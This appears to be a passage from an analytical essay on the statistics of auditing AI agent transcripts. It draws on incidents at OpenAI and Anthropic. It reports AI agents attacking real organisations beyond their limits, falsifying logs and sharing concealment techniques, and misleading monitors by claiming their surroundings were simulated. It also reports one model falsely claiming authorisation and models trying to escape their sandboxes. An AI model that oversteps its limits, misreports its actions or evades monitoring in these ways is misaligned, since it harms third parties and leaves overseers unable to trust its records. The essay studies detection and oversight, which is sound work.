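The 7% figure is probably too low for the agents on the board. The search that produced it missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, and an earlier AI search for deception had missed the false entries entirely. Even at 7%, a random sample of about 40 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one with a false entry. The difficulty was recognising a false entry, not sampling enough transcripts to include one.

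METR also can't rule out more sophisticated falsification that left no trace. It thinks this is unlikely because it would expect to see some cases between the crude tests and a perfect deception, and it found none. The argument is sensible, but nobody can calculate a detection probability from it.

OpenAI's report seems to disagree with METR's, because it says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The reports could both be right if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR's count and worked examples are good evidence that the transcripts it read contained false entries.

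### A perfect reader of a false log

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of s when the log is accurate, and that agents have removed all sign of the harm from a share v of the harmful transcripts. The reviewer's real sensitivity is then

s(1 − v),

and the zero-failure bound after n clean transcripts rises from 3/(ns) to

3/(ns(1 − v)).

If agents have cleaned up 90% of the harmful transcripts, the bound is ten times as high, just as it is when a model recognises 90% of its tests. If they have cleaned up all of them, even a perfect reader has zero sensitivity and there is no bound. The company with a million transcripts could then read every one without a mistake and find none of its 100 failures. Its report that no transcript showed any harm would be true, but it would not be evidence that its agents had done none.

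Planted failures with accurate logs measure only s, so they don't reveal this problem. To measure the effect of false logs, a company would also have to plant transcripts with falsified logs, and it could copy only the kinds of falsification it knew about.

METR's investigation had a sensitivity above zero because the agents had falsified only part of the record. The transcripts still contained the steps they took to prepare the false entries and their written reasoning, in which they often discussed their plans openly. Without that reasoning, the false entries would have been much harder to identify. METR also searched for agents that planned to disguise their reasoning and found none.

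### Records outside the agent's reach

Many agents edited or deleted logs inside their own sandboxes. This didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. METR saw no agent successfully change an earlier entry in its transcript by 13 July, though METR can't rule that out. Keeping the record outside the sandbox therefore seems to have protected entries once OpenAI had stored them.

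The log entries could have been false from the start, because the transcripts relied on what the agent's own environment reported, and some agents had gained control of part of that environment. A company therefore also needs evidence from a source the agent doesn't control. OpenAI is adding sensors to the host machines that run the sandboxes and increasing its monitoring of its networks and user accounts. It also wants several independent controls, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once.

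The host machines may not be separate enough from the agents. On 19 July, after the period METR studied, agents took control of one of these machines. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used the credentials to interfere with its monitoring, but the theft shows that controls that look separate can depend on the same store of secrets.

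Another company's records are harder for an agent to alter, and OpenAI used Hugging Face's records to confirm what had happened. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store.

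Auditors could take this comparison further. Dubach reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the attack, which lasted roughly four and a half days. An auditor could draw 300 of these actions at random from Hugging Face's records and look for each in OpenAI's transcripts, just as election auditors check a machine's count against paper ballots. If all 300 matched, she could say with 95% confidence that the transcripts omitted or misreported at most 1% of the recovered actions. METR used Hugging Face's timeline for technical details but does not report such a check.

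Outside records are less informative about motives. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. His view fits METR's conclusion, but METR could also read the agents' reasoning.

### When agents work together

Coordination can make failures easier to find, because one transcript may lead to many others. Suppose 1,200 of 30,000 runs used the message board. A random sample of 74 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and a reader who noticed the board could use it to find the rest. The investigation went roughly this way. When OpenAI searched for the board's address instead of signs of the break-in, the transcripts it supplied covered more than 90% of the activity, up from about 30%.

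Someone still has to investigate the lead. OpenAI's responders had seen a message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance before the tests resumed.

Coordination can also make a single transcript harder to judge. The agents divided the work, and some did narrow jobs that other agents assigned them. METR found many messages hard to understand without context, and had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them to reconstruct the larger projects. A reviewer who read each transcript separately might have seen only a series of odd technical tasks.

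Agents that cooperate can also share ways of hiding. At least a dozen helped develop the falsification techniques, and nearly a hundred others reproduced them after reading about them on the board. A shared technique has the same effect as a blind spot in a monitor, because a reviewer who can't detect it will miss every agent that uses it.

The incident shows that a method of concealment can spread quickly between agents: at least 30 were falsifying entries by the end of 9 July. The false entries METR found were obvious once it looked for them, so the incident isn't evidence that a shared disguise can defeat an investigation.

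Employees' tips expose many workplace frauds, but METR found no agent in its transcripts that tried to alert a person to the attack. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task. One recognised it as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Some raised concerns on the message board, where only other agents would read them.

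## Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own old cybersecurity tests two days later, on 23 July 2026, for signs that a Claude model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

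The search covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents all happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises. A fourth incident came to light later:

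| Model | What it did | Runs | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied user records and deleted a user's account | 4 | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one victim's credentials to enter its database | 1 | July |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real | 1 | July |
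| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task | 1 | August |

The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If people had read 1,000 transcripts at random, they would have had a 4% chance of picking at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

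Of these tests, Anthropic monitored some high-risk ones before July, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

The victims had not raised an alarm either. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic could not have concluded from three months without complaints that its models had attacked no one.

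### The transcripts missing from the first search

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering material for METR to investigate, and found the fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts.

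This was a gap in the sampling frame, since the 141,006 runs were supposed to be all the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found the January incident only because it had to assemble a file for an outsider.

The office of US Rep. Casar listed questions that it said Anthropic had not fully answered, including which period, models and tests the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A fourth incident is now known, so the July search found three of the four known incidents, a sensitivity of 75%. The true sensitivity is lower if other incidents remain undiscovered.

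### What finding the same four incidents again shows

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which studies models' dangerous abilities, along with training runs, logs of helper agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. A filter first selected the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

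Four incidents are very few for testing a search method. A scan that catches 47% of incidents has a 5% chance of catching four out of four (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence, Anthropic could claim only that its scan catches at least 47% of incidents. Counting the seven runs separately would raise this lower bound to 65%, but four of them attacked the same company in the same exercise, so those four are not independent trials.

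The filter's designers also knew about the four incidents, which had prompted them to look for more cases of models reaching the internet by mistake. A filter designed this way would be expected to catch those four incidents. Its sensitivity to a different kind of incident could be well below 47%.

However, the scan found nothing new, which is decent evidence against further incidents that closely resemble the first four. Suppose the transcripts contained two more incidents, and the scan had the same chance, s, of catching each of the six. The chance that it would find all four known incidents and miss both of the others is s^4(1 − s)^2, which is never more than about 2%.

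The first filter probably also suited its purpose, because a model that breaks into an outside system over the internet will usually leave a network or web address in its transcript. The second stage is harder to judge, because Claude had to pick out the serious cases from 9.2 million transcripts and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many it missed. A person reading 50 transcripts each working day would need more than 700 years to check them all.

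People can also misjudge a correct flag, as happened at OpenAI in June. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments had stayed in use longer.

Anthropic could have tested the first filter by reviewing a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts it did not flag, but it does not report doing so. If reviewers had read 3,000 of them and found no failures, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.1%, which still allows about 470,000 bad transcripts. To show with the same confidence that there were fewer than 100, they would have had to read about 14 million without finding one. Planting several kinds of incidents among the transcripts would have tested both stages with far less reading.

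The claim's wording also leaves out lesser incidents. In an earlier check of its recent internal tests, Anthropic had found models exploiting badly configured sandboxes, though none had compromised anything outside them. The four incidents are not a complete count of Claude's break-ins either. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model access. Anthropic has left that case for a separate assessment.

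Few developers could afford a search on this scale, and those that could may have little reason to attempt one. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it, so a developer that searches less will have fewer incidents to report.

### Two readings of the same transcripts

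After finding a harmful transcript, auditors still have to work out why the model acted as it did. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and in most of their written reasoning they described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation.

In September Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It had since shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the surrounding context. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly written this about only 1% of them. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. Anthropic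 still found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond their task or had tried to hide what they did.

Opus 4.7 instead assumed that its target, which it recognised as a real company, was part of the exercise. When Anthropic interrupted copies of the run to ask whether the model had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

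Later testing also weakened an encouraging finding in the July account. Anthropic had reported that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic warned at the time against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. When it later restarted the run from that moment many times, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded an uncommon outcome.

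These experiments have limits too. A rerun that starts partway through a transcript includes everything the model has already done, which may make it more likely to continue. AI graders classified most of the answers, and Anthropic's staff could not check all of these classifications by hand.

### Replaying the incidents through the monitors

Anthropic also put the first three incidents through several of its safeguards to see which would have caught them. One was part of the offline system it uses to monitor its own agents, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads a transcript and a second filter checks its flags. Another was auto mode, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents. The results varied widely:

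| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, shown the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, not shown the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | No figure | Would probably have missed the incident |
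| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| New live blocking monitors | Caught reliably | Caught reliably | Caught reliably |

In the Mythos 5 run, the model's written reasoning misled the offline monitor, which accepted the model's statements that its surroundings were simulated. In the internal research model's run, the reasoning helped the monitor because the model eventually noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it. Without those remarks, the monitor would probably have seen nothing wrong.

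The monitor would have caught two of the three incidents, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 99%. The figures for individual actions also don't show how likely the monitor is to catch an incident. The Mythos 5 run had about 1,880 actions, so a rate of 1% means roughly 19 flags, yet Anthropic judges that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

Claude was also the reader in the scan of 481 million transcripts, so this result raises a question about how reliable that scan was. The scan did catch the Mythos 5 run, perhaps because its instructions covered access to the real internet more directly. But Anthropic doesn't report how well the same reader detects incidents it has not seen before.

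The cyberattack classifiers would have done little to separate these runs from ordinary tests, despite their impressive results in the table. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They also flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much. This sensitivity would be an advantage in ordinary use, where customers shouldn't be attacking anyone.

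Anthropic built the live blocking monitors after discovering the incidents. It says they catch this behaviour reliably but gives no detection rate. As with OpenAI's improved monitoring, success on the cases that inspired a safeguard is weaker evidence than success on new ones. This concern applies less to the classifiers and auto mode, which existed for other purposes.

### A common response to a rare situation

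The incidents were so few that they could not show how often a model would behave this way. Anthropic therefore built a simulated version, in which an AI auditor gave models a capture-the-flag exercise that they could solve only by going outside its stated limits. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, deceiving a person or publishing a malicious package. In 150 runs, Anthropic found these rates:

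| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

If each model had 150 runs, the margin of error is six to eight percentage points. The two newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5 but indistinguishable from each other.

The high rates are compatible with the handful of incidents in the files because the overall rate of harm is the chance that the situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model then misbehaves. If one ordinary run in 100,000 presented Mythos 5 with such a situation, the model would do serious harm in about eight runs in a million. Reviewers would have to read about 310,000 of those million transcripts, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, whereas two runs of the simulated exercise would give a 97% chance.

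Anthropic could have learned this with little effort before releasing Mythos 5 if it had thought of the situation. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. Its tests before release gave only a faint warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

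The behaviour also appeared in training. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. A random sample of 1,000 episodes would have had a 22% chance of containing at least one of these.

Anthropic cautions that a fixed test would probably have produced lower rates than 82%, 31% and 33%, because the AI auditor was actively trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It adds that nobody knows how often the necessary conditions arise in real use, and that the ranking of the models may depend on details of the auditor's design.

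The most serious difficulty is that the models correctly identified the test as a simulation. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had described some part of the situation as fake. In about three quarters of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models also did harm only after describing the environment as simulated. As with other tests that models recognise, the rates of harm may not carry over to situations they treat as real. But Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation, so its correct guess in the test is only partly reassuring.

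In one of two further simulations, models worked on coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely of its models to do this, although its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The other simulation was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

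METR is now checking all this independently. Anthropic has given it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks that either side can propose to extend. This scope is wider than that of METR's investigation at OpenAI. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues did not test the scan either.

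### 133 million exchanges without a filter

Anthropic also needed a large search to assess an eleven-month gap in its safeguards, which it disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

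A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to look at them. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now says the risk from its models at that time was low, rather than very low as it had stated.

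To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff then read some of them:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Contractors' deliberate red-team exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
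| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear case of misuse. They read all of the 62, so that result is limited only by their judgement. But they read only 30 of the 378 red-team transcripts. Finding no clear misuse in those 30 means, at 95% confidence, that at most 34 of the 378 (9%) are cases of misuse.

Those 34 matter because red-team work was the best cover for misuse. The contractors' job was to ask for dangerous information, so someone who really wanted it would have looked like everyone else. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its suppliers, and that a red-team role would have been enough. Staff checked every transcript in the group where misuse would have stood out, but only about one in twelve in the group where it would have blended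 in. At 50 a day, one person could have read the other 348 in about a week.

Reading the 30 transcripts could not show whether the exchanges that Sonnet 5 did not flag were harmless. If readers had drawn 30 of those instead and found them all harmless, the upper bound on the harmful share would have been 9.5%, or more than 12 million exchanges. Whether the search missed harmful exchanges depends on Sonnet 5's sensitivity, for which The Next Web gives no figure. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

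In April 2026, Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had already been open for several weeks.
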